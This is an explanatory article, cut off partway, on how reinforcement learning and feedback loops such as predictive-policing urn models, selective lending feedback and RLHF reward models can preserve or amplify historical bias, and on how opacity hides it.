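# How reinforcement learning can entrench historical bias in AI decisions, and how opacity hides it

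## What reinforcement learning learns from, and what bias and opacity mean

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system on feedback about its own output. The system acts, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Engineers use it to choose which videos a site recommends, to match drivers with passengers and to train chatbots. Critics worry about feedback from a world that has treated some groups worse than others.

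The American student lender Earnest Operations is an example of such a history, although the case rests on allegations that the company denies. In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement under which Earnest would pay $2.5 million (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the agreement that ended the investigation, describes how Earnest scored applications to refinance student loans using variables and weights that people had chosen. Until September 2017 one variable was the cohort default rate, the average rate of loan default associated with the applicant's college. The office alleges that this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, and that Earnest later designed the model for a second loan product at least partly to replicate its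 decisions on the first. Rejected applicants did not always learn the real reason. Staff chose reasons from a drop-down menu that at times left out the educational variables, and when the software failed to generate a reason, an employee had to supply one without knowing why the model had rejected the applicant.

None of these allegations involves reinforcement learning. Two claims are in dispute about what would happen if a lender with this sort of past handed its decisions to a system that learns from feedback. The first is that training would continue or strengthen the old pattern, because the pattern has shaped the feedback. The second is that nobody outside the system, and perhaps nobody inside the company, would be able to see enough to detect or challenge this.

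### The update cycle

Bousoulas and Grassitelli (2025), in *AI-Powered Credit Limit Decisions for Revolving Credit*, explored reinforcement learning for setting credit limits at Advanzia Bank in Luxembourg, and credit limits make a convenient example. With invented numbers, the cycle runs like this. A customer's record comes in. The policy, which is the rule for choosing an action, gives each option a probability: say 70 per cent for leaving the limit alone and 30 per cent for raising it. The system draws one of the two and the bank carries it out. Some months later the reward arrives. The reward is the number that training tries to make as large as possible, and here it might be interest earned minus losses. A simple learner keeps a running estimate of what each option earns with customers of this type, and moves that estimate part of the way towards each new result:

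new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

where α is a step size between 0 and 1. If the estimate for raising the limit stood at €10, the raise brought in €30 and α is 0.1, the estimate moves to €12. The policy then makes raises a little more likely, the next customer arrives, and the cycle starts again. Some methods skip the estimates and adjust the probabilities directly. Fuller versions add up rewards over many steps, since a higher limit today changes what the customer owes next year. Where each choice stands alone and has no effect on the next situation, researchers speak of a bandit problem, after the gambler who learns what a slot machine pays only by pulling its lever.

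A system that always took the option with the best estimate could get stuck. If a few early raises happened to turn out badly, its estimate for raises would fall, it would stop offering them, and no later result would correct the mistake. The remedy is exploration, which means choosing an option partly to learn about it. Some of these trials will go badly, so companies limit exploration. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a YouTube experiment in which engineers let a partly random policy handle five per cent of traffic. Training on the data from that traffic raised the time people spent watching by 0.07 per cent.

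Most machine learning in use is supervised. Developers collect a fixed set of examples with the right answer attached to each, such as past loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted", and fit a model to reproduce the answers. In reinforcement learning, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner never receives the correct action. It gets a reward after acting, and that reward may be late, rare, noisy or incomplete. The €30 in the example measures how well the raise turned out, but not what leaving the limit alone would have earned.

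The data also change as the policy changes. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* that a policy's settings reflect data gathered by its earlier versions, and that the current policy affects the data later versions will learn from. Biased records in a fixed dataset don't change, and someone could in principle go through them. But when a policy keeps learning, an inherited bias that skews its early choices also helps determine what evidence the system will have later.

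### Where the reward comes from

Someone has to decide what counts as reward. In Facebook's Horizon platform, which Rawat takes as the clearest public account of a working system, engineers do this by setting weights. The platform records a list of business measurements, M, after each decision and computes the reward only at training time, as the weighted sum R = w·M. Training with different weights w would produce a different policy from the same records. For phone notifications, the measurements were users' activity and interactions, and the weights included a penalty for each notification sent.

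The raw material for the reward comes from three places, and bias can get into each by its own route.

*Observed outcomes* are what happened after the system acted, such as minutes watched, debts recovered or loans repaid. In one respect they are the most objective source, because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the person. But the system normally receives an outcome only for the option it chose, a problem known as selective feedback.

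Developers use *human ratings* when no outcome can show which answer is better, as with a question about grief. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and their comparisons supply the reward, usually through a second model trained to imitate the raters. Training then reinforces whatever the raters prefer, for good reasons or bad.

*Automatic checks* do not need a customer or a rater. A program compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs a model's code against a set of tests, and returns pass or fail. The result does not depend on anyone's views about women or immigrants. But these checks work only for tasks with answers that a machine can verify, so they cannot judge whether an applicant would make a good nurse. Training on them can therefore leave a model's treatment of people unchanged, or change it as a side effect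 that the reward does not measure.

### Which systems really use it

Public argument about biased algorithms centers on loans, hiring and policing, where reinforcement learning proper is rare. Rawat's list of confirmed deployments consists of recommendation, notifications, advertising auctions, ride dispatch, stock control, video compression, chip layout, building cooling and language model training. Rawat also warns that many papers described as "real-world" report only simulations or tests on old data. Deployed reinforcement learning usually controls one narrow part of a larger system. YouTube's learned policy selects candidate videos, which a separate model then ranks. At the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi, an older matching method assigns drivers to orders every two seconds, using estimates of long-run value from reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters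 in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (2026) describes the same design, in which a learned policy tunes the settings of an existing controller that paces advertisers' spending.

Bousoulas and Grassitelli describe the adoption of reinforcement learning in banking as limited. One exception, *Reinforcement Learning for Debt Pricing* (2025), reports a live system at a large financial institution that decides how big a discount to offer people who have fallen behind on debts. The system collected more money with smaller average discounts than the policies it was compared against. Its decisions affect individuals' finances, but they are very different from deciding who may borrow.

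Bank lending models are ordinary predictors. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which draws on discussions with large American banks, describes models that learn from a single batch of labelled data and then stay fixed until developers launch an update. Banks have largely avoided models that update continuously because they doubt they could manage the risks. Yet fixed models also have a feedback loop. Communities with less access to credit may have lower scores on average, those scores restrict their access further, and developers train the next model on the resulting records.

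*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes the same cycle in hiring, where a model learns about the skills only of people the firm hired, and in policing, where a model registers crime only in places officers patrolled. Like reinforcement learning systems, retrained predictors such as these make decisions that shape the data they learn from next. But they are trained to predict accurately, not rewarded for the decision itself, and they do not explore unless someone deliberately adds exploration. A study of a retrained lending model is therefore good evidence about feedback loops but weak evidence about what happens when a system pursues a reward.

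Reinforcement learning reaches the most people through language models. Rawat classes them separately from the other deployments because the learning takes place before release. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, with human comparisons, and customers then used the finished policy. An employer who asks a chatbot to rank job applications relies on that earlier reinforcement learning, even though the chatbot does not learn while it ranks them.

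### What "bias" can mean

Historical bias is a pattern in records or judgments that reflects past unequal treatment of a group rather than the quality the decision should be based on. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes an engineer who trains a model on human ratings of job candidates and finds that it seldom recommends women. The engineer collects many more samples, but nothing changes, because the ratings are a poor proxy for qualification and the new ones have the same fault.

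Suresh and Guttag classify that example as "measurement bias" and use "historical bias" more broadly, for harm that arises even when the data describe the world perfectly. In 2018 women held five per cent of chief executive posts at Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" that returned five per cent women would be accurate, but people might still have good reason not to want that result. Feedback that tracks people's real performance could in principle correct an old record that is wrong about them. But if the record correctly describes a gap that past exclusion produced, accurate feedback will confirm it, and only a change in the goal or in the world will close the gap.

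A bias can be measured in several ways, even when its source is known. One measure is the selection rate, the share of each group that gets the loan or the interview. Another is the error rate, such as the share of creditworthy people whom the lender wrongly refuses. Equalising selection rates can make error rates unequal. Suppose each of two groups has 100 applicants, and 60 in group A but only 40 in group B would repay. A lender with perfect foresight approves exactly those people, so it makes no errors and its approval rates are 60 and 40 per cent. If it must instead approve 50 per cent of each group, it refuses ten people in group A who would have repaid, one in six of the creditworthy. It refuses no creditworthy people in group B, but makes ten loans there that will go bad.

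Stereotyped associations are a different kind of bias. They lie in what a system puts next to a group's name or picture, and they can do harm even when the system isn't deciding who gets a loan or a job. Suresh and Guttag cite a search engine that showed more advertisements about criminal records when people searched for African American names. They call this a representational harm, as opposed to the allocative harm of withholding a resource. Training could teach a chatbot to avoid every stereotype in conversation without making its ranking of CVs any less biased, so a good score on one measure doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

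Training can preserve, amplify or correct a disparity on any one measure. If approval rates differ by 20 percentage points before training, a gap of about 20 points afterwards means training has preserved the disparity, a gap of 30 means it has amplified it, and a gap of 10 means it has at least partly corrected it. Which of these applies depends on the baseline, because a model might match the human decisions it replaced and still be more skewed than it was before its last round of training. Training entrenches a disparity when it preserves or amplifies it and also makes it harder to undo, for example because the records that would expose the mistake no longer accumulate. Pagan and colleagues conclude that feedback loops can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce bias, depending on which part of the decision process the loop feeds back into.

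### Three kinds of opacity

A system is opaque when an affected person, an auditor or the operator cannot find out how or why it reached a decision. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes three kinds of opacity in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016). *Secrecy* is when a company or state deliberately hides its method to protect a trade secret or stop people gaming the system. *Lack of technical literacy* means that most people cannot read the code or model even when it is disclosed. *Complexity* is a problem even for specialists, because a model that learns from large amounts of data may combine its inputs in ways that match no human reasoning, so that an expert with full access to it still cannot explain a particular decision.

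These kinds of opacity need different remedies. A court order can end secrecy, and an independent expert can make up for an applicant's lack of training, but neither makes a complex model simple. Cases do not always fit one kind. The Earnest employee who had to explain a refusal without understanding how the model reached it may have faced a model that was too complex, or may only have lacked good tools. The drop-down menu that lacked the true reason was neither secret nor complicated.

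Lambert and colleagues note that failures in reinforcement learning are hard to trace to a cause because the policy's current settings, its stored data and its environment all affect one another. The explanation for a decision may lie in a long run of earlier decisions and rewards, which a copy of the current model does not contain.

People who expect reinforcement learning to entrench bias give different reasons. Some say a system's own decisions keep it from getting evidence against old bias, others that human raters pass their prejudices into the reward, and others that optimisation itself favours whatever was already common. Critics of this view reply that exploration and better-chosen rewards make reinforcement learning one of the few methods able to correct a bad record. Researchers are now testing some of these predictions with measurements on language models. On opacity, some argue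 that hidden causes let bias persist, while others argue that an auditor can find bias by testing what a system does, without an explanation of how it works. Even if auditors can do this, a person who has been refused may still have no way to contest the decision.

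## The case that a system's own decisions keep old bias alive

A lender has to make a loan to find out whether the applicant will repay it. In a hypothetical example, a repaid loan earns €100 and a default costs €900, so lending is profitable when more than 90 per cent of borrowers repay. In the lender's records, 85 per cent of borrowers from one neighbourhood repaid. But those records date from years when the lender charged people there far higher interest, which caused some of the defaults. On ordinary terms, 95 per cent would repay. A system trained on the records refuses everyone from the neighbourhood, so it gets no new repayment data from there and its estimate stays at 85 per cent for as long as it runs.

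If the records had instead overestimated repayment, at 95 per cent when the truth was 85, the system would have made the loans, lost money and lowered its estimate. Selective feedback therefore tends to correct errors in a group's favour but not errors against it. The loans the lender does make perform well, so it has no reason to suspect a problem, and an audit of only those loans would miss it too. A reinforcement learner that stops raising credit limits after a few bad results likewise stops getting the results that could correct its estimate.

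The argument holds only if a system refuses nearly all applicants from a group and has no other way to learn how they would have done. A refused applicant who borrows from a competitor leaves a repayment record with a credit bureau, which the first lender can buy. A lender that approves a few borderline cases from the neighbourhood will see most of them repay, and a system that explores makes some of these loans on purpose. The argument is strongest where refused people have nowhere else to prove themselves, for instance when one employer dominates a town.

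### Patrols drawn from an urn

The best-known mathematical version concerns police patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes a model with one officer and two areas, A and B. Each morning the officer draws a ball from an urn, goes to A if it is red or B if it is black, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, he or she adds another ball of the same colour. The balls record where police have found crime, and the share of red balls is the chance that A gets the next patrol.

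The urn is a simple reinforcement learner, unlike the forecasting software that police use, and its reward is each crime found. Economists have used such urns to model how people learn to play games.

Suppose a visit to either area has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime, and the urn starts with 60 red balls for A and 40 black balls for B because police used to patrol A more heavily. In the first 1,000 days, the officer goes to A about 600 times and finds about 60 crimes, and goes to B about 400 times and finds about 40. The urn now holds roughly 120 red balls and 80 black ones, so the record has doubled but A's share is still 60 per cent.

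Chance pushes the share up or down early on, and then it settles. Ensign and colleagues use a known theorem to show that A's long-run share is a random draw from the distribution Beta(n_r, n_b), where n_r and n_b are the starting numbers of red and black balls. This distribution covers the fractions between 0 and 1, with the probability of a fraction x proportional to

x^(n_r − 1) × (1 − x)^(n_b − 1)

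and its mean is n_r / (n_r + n_b). For 60 and 40 the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.05. A therefore usually ends up with between 50 and 70 per cent of patrols for ever, when an equal split would be right, and it falls below half in only about one run in fifty. Starting counts of 6 and 4 have the same mean, but A then falls below half in about one run in four. A longer biased record fixes the outcome more firmly. The crime rate does not appear in the formula at all.

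Suppose instead that crime is slightly more common in B, so that a visit there finds crime 11 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent in A. With the same starting counts, the first 1,000 days add about 60 red balls and 44 black ones, and B's share rises from 40 per cent to just over 41. Because each visit to B finds more crime on average, B's share of visits keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues prove that it tends to 100 per cent. Their goal is patrols in proportion to crime, which would give B 52.4 per cent.

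The equal-rates urn preserves historical bias because nothing pulls the share away from the old record. When the rates differ, the starting counts do not decide the limit. An urn that began with 99 red balls and one black would also end with every patrol in B, so an area with a bad reputation but slightly less crime than its neighbour would eventually lose that reputation. The harm in this case is that a one-point difference in crime eventually sends every patrol to one area.

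If the urn starts at 60 and 40 and follows its average course, with one visit a day, it would take about 65,000 visits, or nearly 180 years, for B to get more than half of the patrols. Reaching nine-tenths would take around a quadrillion visits. Even with unequal rates, the starting counts would matter a great deal over any period that a city could observe.

Patrols concentrate in one area faster when the gap in crime is wider. Forgetting old records also speeds this up, because it keeps the urn small and gives each new record more weight. Ensign and colleagues ran a version in which every ball had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing after each round. They used two areas of Oakland, California, with 609 and 379 past drug incidents and estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. Within 1,000 simulated days, the busier area's share of patrols was moving towards 100 per cent, though a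 share proportional to the estimated rates would have been 56.7 per cent. Since that area had both the longer record and the higher estimated rate, the test cannot separate the effect of history from the effect of a real difference in crime.

The urn model goes wrong in a slightly different way from the lender. The lender has no evidence about the people it refuses, whereas the officer keeps visiting both areas but adds up the crimes found without dividing by the number of visits. A learner that tracked the average result per visit would come close to the true rates of 10 and 11 per cent. But if its reward were the number of crimes found, it would still send nearly every patrol to B, where a visit is more likely to find a crime. Concentrating patrols this way is the right answer for a system that maximises crimes found, and is a failure only if the goal is proportional policing.

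### Reports from residents, and a correction

Police also hear about crimes from residents, whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues add these reports to the urn and weight them relative to the crimes that officers discover. When the two areas have equal crime, any steady flow of accurate reports eventually removes the influence of the starting counts, and patrols settle at an even split. With crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent and equal weight on reports and discoveries, their formula puts B's long-run share at 53.6 per cent, which is very close to the correct 52.4 and far from 100.

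Ensign and colleagues emphasise that reports reduce the runaway effect without removing it, and the error grows as crime rates diverge. For the two Oakland areas, the formula gives the busier one about 60 per cent of patrols instead of 56.7. That error is modest, so in this model adding reports as a second source of evidence removes most of the runaway effect.

However, the reports have to be accurate. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used victims' reports and left out arrests. The simulation predicted fewer hotspots in districts where fewer victims went to the police, regardless of how much crime occurred there. Places where people distrust the police can therefore lose protection, which is a different harm from too many patrols.

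Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that discounts discoveries from places officers visit often. If police go to one area on 90 per cent of days and another on the remaining 10 per cent, the system discards 90 per cent of the crimes they find in the first area and 10 per cent of those they find in the second. In the example with 60 and 40 balls and equal crime, it would keep 40 per cent of A's 60 discoveries and 60 per cent of B's 40, which is 24 from each. With B's rate at 11 per cent, it would keep 24 and 26.4, a ratio of 10 to 11. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people whom their sampling method was more likely to reach.

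Because the correction only filters the incoming records, a police department could apply it without seeing the vendor's code. Ensign and colleagues tested it on the published algorithm of PredPol, one of the most widely used predictive policing products, in 300 simulated years of Oakland patrols. The split of patrols varied widely from run to run without the filter, but stayed around the correct ratio, with considerable noise, once the filter was added. They warn that the correction may fail if neither discoveries nor reports reflect the true amount of crime.

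Reweighting also requires some data from each area. An area that gets one patrol in ten still produces records, but a lender that refuses a whole neighbourhood has no repayment records from it to count more heavily. The correction therefore suits patrols much better than lending, unless the lender first makes some exploratory loans there.

### The Oakland simulation

The Oakland data came from *To predict and serve?*, in which Lum and Isaac (2016) examined what PredPol's algorithm would do with real police records. The algorithm uses the type, place and time of past crimes, but not anyone's race, to predict the next day's crime in each small square of a city. Recent crimes raise the prediction most, much as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks.

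Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because they could compare police records with a health survey. They created a synthetic population with the same demographics as Oakland's and combined it with the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how many drug users lived in each square. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were poor and not white, than elsewhere.

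They then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have directed patrols at Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and at people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in every group. This run had no feedback, and the model only reproduced the pattern in its records. To add feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that every targeted patrol would increase the crime recorded at that spot by 20 per cent, and they fed the extra crimes back into the algorithm. The gap in predicted crime between targeted squares and other areas then grew wider than it had in the run without feedback.

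The twofold disparity depends on the survey-based estimates of drug use, while the widening depends on the 20 per cent, which was assumed rather than measured. Critics objected that people do not always take drugs at home, that PredPol does not forecast drug crime, and that it uses crime reports rather than arrests. Lum answered them in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. About 65 per cent of the Oakland records concerned possession, and research suggests that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at parties and clubs. The records also included reports that led to no arrest. Lum argued that any police data with uneven coverage would cause the same problem, and that the widening would occur even if the estimates of drug use were wrong.

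Oakland did not field-test PredPol. According to The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*, the city budgeted $158,400 over two years for the software, but the police department cancelled the contract after an internal committee found no credible evidence that the software reduced crime and worried about its effect on minority neighbourhoods.

### What happened where police used the software

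PredPol's founders have disputed the size of the problem. *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing*, by one of the founders, the anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham, simulates officers who misclassify crimes because of prejudice. According to Semsar and colleagues, officers had to downgrade a substantial share of crimes before the model's settings changed noticeably, but wrongly upgrading 10 per cent was enough.

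The founders also had data from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013. Each day officers received a map of 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. The map came from either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random, and the officers did not know which. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference in the Black, Latino and white shares of arrests between the algorithm's days and the analyst's days. Arrests inside the boxes were roughly twice as high on the algorithm's days, but its boxes also contained more crime. Arrests per crime on those days were about the same as on the analyst's days in two divisions and lower in the third.

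This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more skewed than the analysts' maps did. It does not show that the analysts' maps were fair, and Brantingham and colleagues say their results cannot establish whether the arrests were biased to begin with. An algorithm that preserved an existing disparity would have produced the same result. The trial also could not easily have detected a feedback loop, because the two methods alternated at random from day to day, and crimes recorded on one method's days could shape the other's later maps. The algorithm used reports of burglary and car crime, and the founders expected worse results from a system trained on arrests or on offences that officers can choose whether to pursue.

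The American news organisation The Markup (2021) reported on a later, less reassuring study led by one of PredPol's founders. The study estimated that PredPol would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers found a way to reduce the disparity, but it made the predictions somewhat less accurate. The company did not adopt it, and its chief executive told The Markup that the change would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

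The Markup analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 American cities and counties, which the company had left unprotected online. In 20 of these places, most white residents lived in areas that the software targeted less than the median area or not at all. The same was true of most Black residents in four places and most Latino residents in seven. Yet in the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrests in predicted areas were no more frequent on days with a prediction than on days without one. Almost no department would disclose how officers had responded to the predictions. If officers mostly ignored them, the skewed predictions were unlikely to produce the arrests that would have confirmed them.

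Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, comes closest to observing the loop directly. In November 2019 a large American jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used, which changed the boxes on officers' maps. The software kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes officers received with similar ones they never saw. Sending boxes to officers reduced serious property and violent crime in those areas by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes, or nearly 30 per cent.

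For crimes like burglary, the loop should tend to dampen itself, because patrols reduce crime, fewer crimes enter the record, and the prediction falls. Traffic incidents, which officers mostly find by looking, appeared to rise instead, though the evidence is weaker. A system trained on such offences would keep sending officers back to the same streets. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes go into the prediction. The 20 per cent increase that Lum and Isaac assumed is therefore plausible for drug possession, but recorded burglary probably falls. Calls about shots fired, which PredPol did use in this jurisdiction, rose in the boxes that officers received, so even reports can depend on where the police go.

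Racial disparities in arrests grew in these boxes even though serious crime fell. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime went down, with no matching fall for Black people, and traffic arrests shifted towards Black people. Jabri compared the boxes with places that got no box, while Brantingham and colleagues compared the algorithm with analysts who also sent officers to boxes, so both findings can be true. The extra disparity may come from what officers do in any place marked as high-risk, whether an algorithm or an analyst marked it.

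Semsar and colleagues simulated policing in Baltimore using the city's real crime records. Each method learned for 300 days from the crimes its own patrols detected and, in four of the eight settings, from residents' reports as well. PredPol and the older practice of mapping hotspots both came to concentrate patrols. PredPol had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five of the settings, but the researchers warn that its bias grew faster and that its advantage might not last. When the methods learned from all types of crime, PredPol and one form of hotspot mapping drifted towards white neighbourhoods, so a feedback loop can also amplify a gap unrelated to well-known past discrimination.

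### When decisions change the people

In the urn model, crime stays the same whatever the police do, and in the lending example, a refusal doesn't change people's ability to repay. But decisions can also change the quality the system is trying to measure.

The economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury set out the classic version of this argument in their 1993 paper *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* In their model, employers cannot see whether a worker has the skills for a good job, so they rely on an imperfect signal such as a test score. If they believe that few members of a group are skilled, they demand a higher score from that group. Training then pays less for its members, so fewer of them train, and the employers' belief comes true.

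This can happen even when two groups have equal ability. In an invented example, the good job is worth an extra €10,000. In group A, training raises the chance of getting it from 10 to 70 per cent, so training is worth €6,000. Group B faces a stricter standard, so training raises the chance only from 5 to 25 per cent and is worth €2,000. A person whose training would cost €4,000 will train if they are in A but not if they are in B. An employer who looks at the results will find that people in B really are less skilled on average.

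This is harder to correct than a lack of evidence. In the lending example, a few trial loans would expose the mistake, but a few trial hires from group B would confirm the employer's opinion because it is now accurate. A lasting improvement in B's prospects would change the outcome if its members came to expect it. Coate and Loury found that even a hiring quota might not achieve this. A quota can end the stereotype, but it can also lead employers to lower the standard for B so far that its members still have too little reason to train.

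Lydia Liu and colleagues applied the argument to machine learning in 2020, in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making When Individuals Invest Rationally*. They replaced the employer with a decision rule that an institution keeps updating for its own benefit, while people decide whether to invest in qualifying. Subsidising the cost of qualifying improved outcomes for the disadvantaged group. Using a separate rule for each group worked well if the rules predicted perfectly, but otherwise it could help or harm, depending on where the groups started.

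These mathematical models show that a self-confirming gap can arise between equally able groups, but not how much of any real gap arose that way. They also assume that people know their chances and respond to them, which is more realistic for a published admissions rule than for a secret hiring model.

A decision-maker can also contribute more directly to the bad outcomes its system observes. Pagan and colleagues give the example of a lender that charges higher interest to people it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. Gebru (2019) makes a similar argument about technology companies in *Race and Gender*. If a workplace is hostile to women or Black employees, they are less likely to succeed there, and a hiring model trained on employees' success will then score similar applicants lower.

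### Where the loop enters

Pagan and colleagues sort feedback loops by the part of the process that a decision changes. They compared the loops by simulating a platform with 1,000 users in two groups and switching on one loop at a time. In the simulation, a system decides whether to recommend a particular item to each user.

| What the decision changes | Example outside the simulation | What happened in the simulation |
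|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Students from a group with low admission rates stop applying | Group 2 shrank from 504 users to 89 |
| The people themselves | News recommendations shift readers' opinions | The groups' interests moved further apart |
| The recorded facts about a person | Repaying a loan raises a credit score | The system's underestimate of group 2's interest disappeared |
| Which cases the model learns from | A lender sees repayment only from people it approved | Prediction errors vanished quickly for group 1 and slowly for group 2 |
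| The outcome | Higher interest makes default more likely | Predictions drifted away from users' true interest in both groups |

The loop that removed the bias worked because each round added accurate new information about people the system had underrated. The loop through training cases is the lender's problem of selective feedback, and here it eventually corrected itself. Group 2 was less interested in the item on average, so the system rarely recommended it to them and learned little about them. But the click histories it relied on were noisy, so a user from group 2 occasionally scored above the cut-off by luck and got the recommendation. These lucky cases slowly supplied the missing evidence. A strict cut-off applied to precisely measured applicants would not produce them.

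## The case that human ratings carry bias into the reward

In RLHF, a chatbot's reward comes from people's comparisons of answers rather than from an outcome such as a repaid loan. The comparisons are new, but the raters grew up with old ideas about who makes a good nurse or engineer, and those ideas can affect which answer they choose.

### From comparisons to a score

A rater sees a prompt and two answers, A and B, and picks one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to fit a reward model, usually a language model altered so that it gives each answer a single score, r. The fitting relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

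P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 raters in 100 will choose A. If 73 raters in 100 did choose A, fitting adjusts the two scores until they are about one point apart. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction.

Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the reference model, the chatbot as it was before this training. The reward model scores new answers that no rater has compared, so anything it has wrongly learned from the raters affects those scores too. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same formula but trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

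### Raters who share a prejudice

Suppose two equally good stories differ only in that the nurse is a woman in one and a man in the other, and 60 out of 100 raters choose the story with the woman. The fitted scores will differ by ln(60/40), or about 0.4, in favour of the story with the female nurse. Individual raters' quirks tend to cancel out, but a leaning that most of them share does not. Adding more raters of the same kind only makes the estimate of that leaning more precise. The hiring data in Suresh and Guttag's example had the same problem.

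Such leanings are easy to look for in pictures, because gender and skin colour are visible. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) examines two large datasets in which people compared computer-generated images. Where one image showed a man and the other a woman, the pairs were sorted by activity, such as baking or fishing. Raters preferred men for 18 of 26 activities in the dataset HPDv2, and women for 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic. These counts are weak evidence of a shared view about gender, because if raters had no leaning, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would turn up about one time in 13, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 nearly half the time. White figures accounted for 43 per cent of the preferences in one dataset and 40 per cent in the other, more than any other group, though that partly depends on whom the image generators drew.

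Cai and colleagues also compared a video generator before and after training with a reward model built on HPDv2. When the prompt gave a person's ethnicity but not their gender, the share of men rose from about 74 to 76 per cent, so most of the imbalance existed before this training.

The evidence on race is stronger. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave image reward models sets of matched pictures that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. HPS, which learned from HPDv2, and ImageReward, a similar model, both ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even when the prompt was an insult such as "dishonest". The models therefore seem to score White faces higher in general, not just when the prompt describes a good quality.

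The researchers then used the scores to steer an image generator. They began with pictures of people of various races, paired each with a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a doctor", and repeatedly adjusted the generator's random starting noise to raise the score. According to an automatic classifier, 89 per cent of the people who had not looked White at the start looked White at the end with HPS, and 76 per cent with ImageReward. People who looked White at the start nearly always stayed that way.

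Guiding the generator with scores from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions and has not learned from raters' comparisons, turned 36 per cent of the non-White subjects White. HPS is a version of CLIP trained further on raters' choices. The difference between 36 per cent with CLIP and 89 per cent with HPS suggests that the raters added to a bias CLIP already had, although the two models' scores may also differ in how strongly they affect the generator.

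Reward models also gave male faces higher scores for occupations in which most American workers are men, and female faces higher scores where most are women. To that extent, the scores accurately reflected an unequal labour market. But the models also scored men higher for a substantial number of mostly female occupations, and Abdel Magid and colleagues found no mostly male occupations for which they scored women higher.

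### One score for people who disagree

Raters can disadvantage a group without being prejudiced. Suppose 70 of 100 raters come from one community, where 80 per cent prefer answer A, and 30 come from another, where 80 per cent prefer answer B. Answer A gets 56 votes from the first community and 6 from the second, 62 in all. The formula treats this as a mild preference for A among 100 similar people and sets the scores about 0.5 apart. A chatbot trained to score as highly as possible will tend to give everybody A, although most of the second community prefer B, and it will tend to favour the larger community on every other question that divides people this way.

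The result also depends on who the raters are. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) note in *Rejected Dialects* that most reward datasets have limited documentation about their raters.

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested whose opinions seven open reward models reflect. Each model scored every possible answer to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Elle converted the scores into percentages and measured how close they came to the answers of 60 social groups. Some models were much closer to public opinion than others, but the groups they matched best were largely the same. The average correlation between the models' group rankings was 0.67, where 1 would mean an identical order.

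The models came closest to Southerners with less formal education, and people with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high. Some religious groups and people at the political extremes ranked low. A critic of historical bias would not predict this order. It may arise because a reward model with weak preferences spreads its percentages almost evenly over the options, and so resembles whichever groups were most divided among themselves. The study is good evidence that reward models represent some groups better than others, but not that the better-represented groups are those that have traditionally held power.

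Elle tried three ways of adding a description to the prompt to tell the model whom to represent, such as an instruction to answer as a woman would. The effects were small, and most models matched a group's opinions better without the description.

### Credit for the wrong feature

A comparison records which answer a rater preferred but not why. Suppose raters compare reference letters for a female engineer. The well-written letters all happen to call her warm and caring, while the clumsy ones describe her technical work. The raters care only about the writing and choose the better-written letter 80 per cent of the time, which implies a reward gap of ln(80/20), or 1.39.

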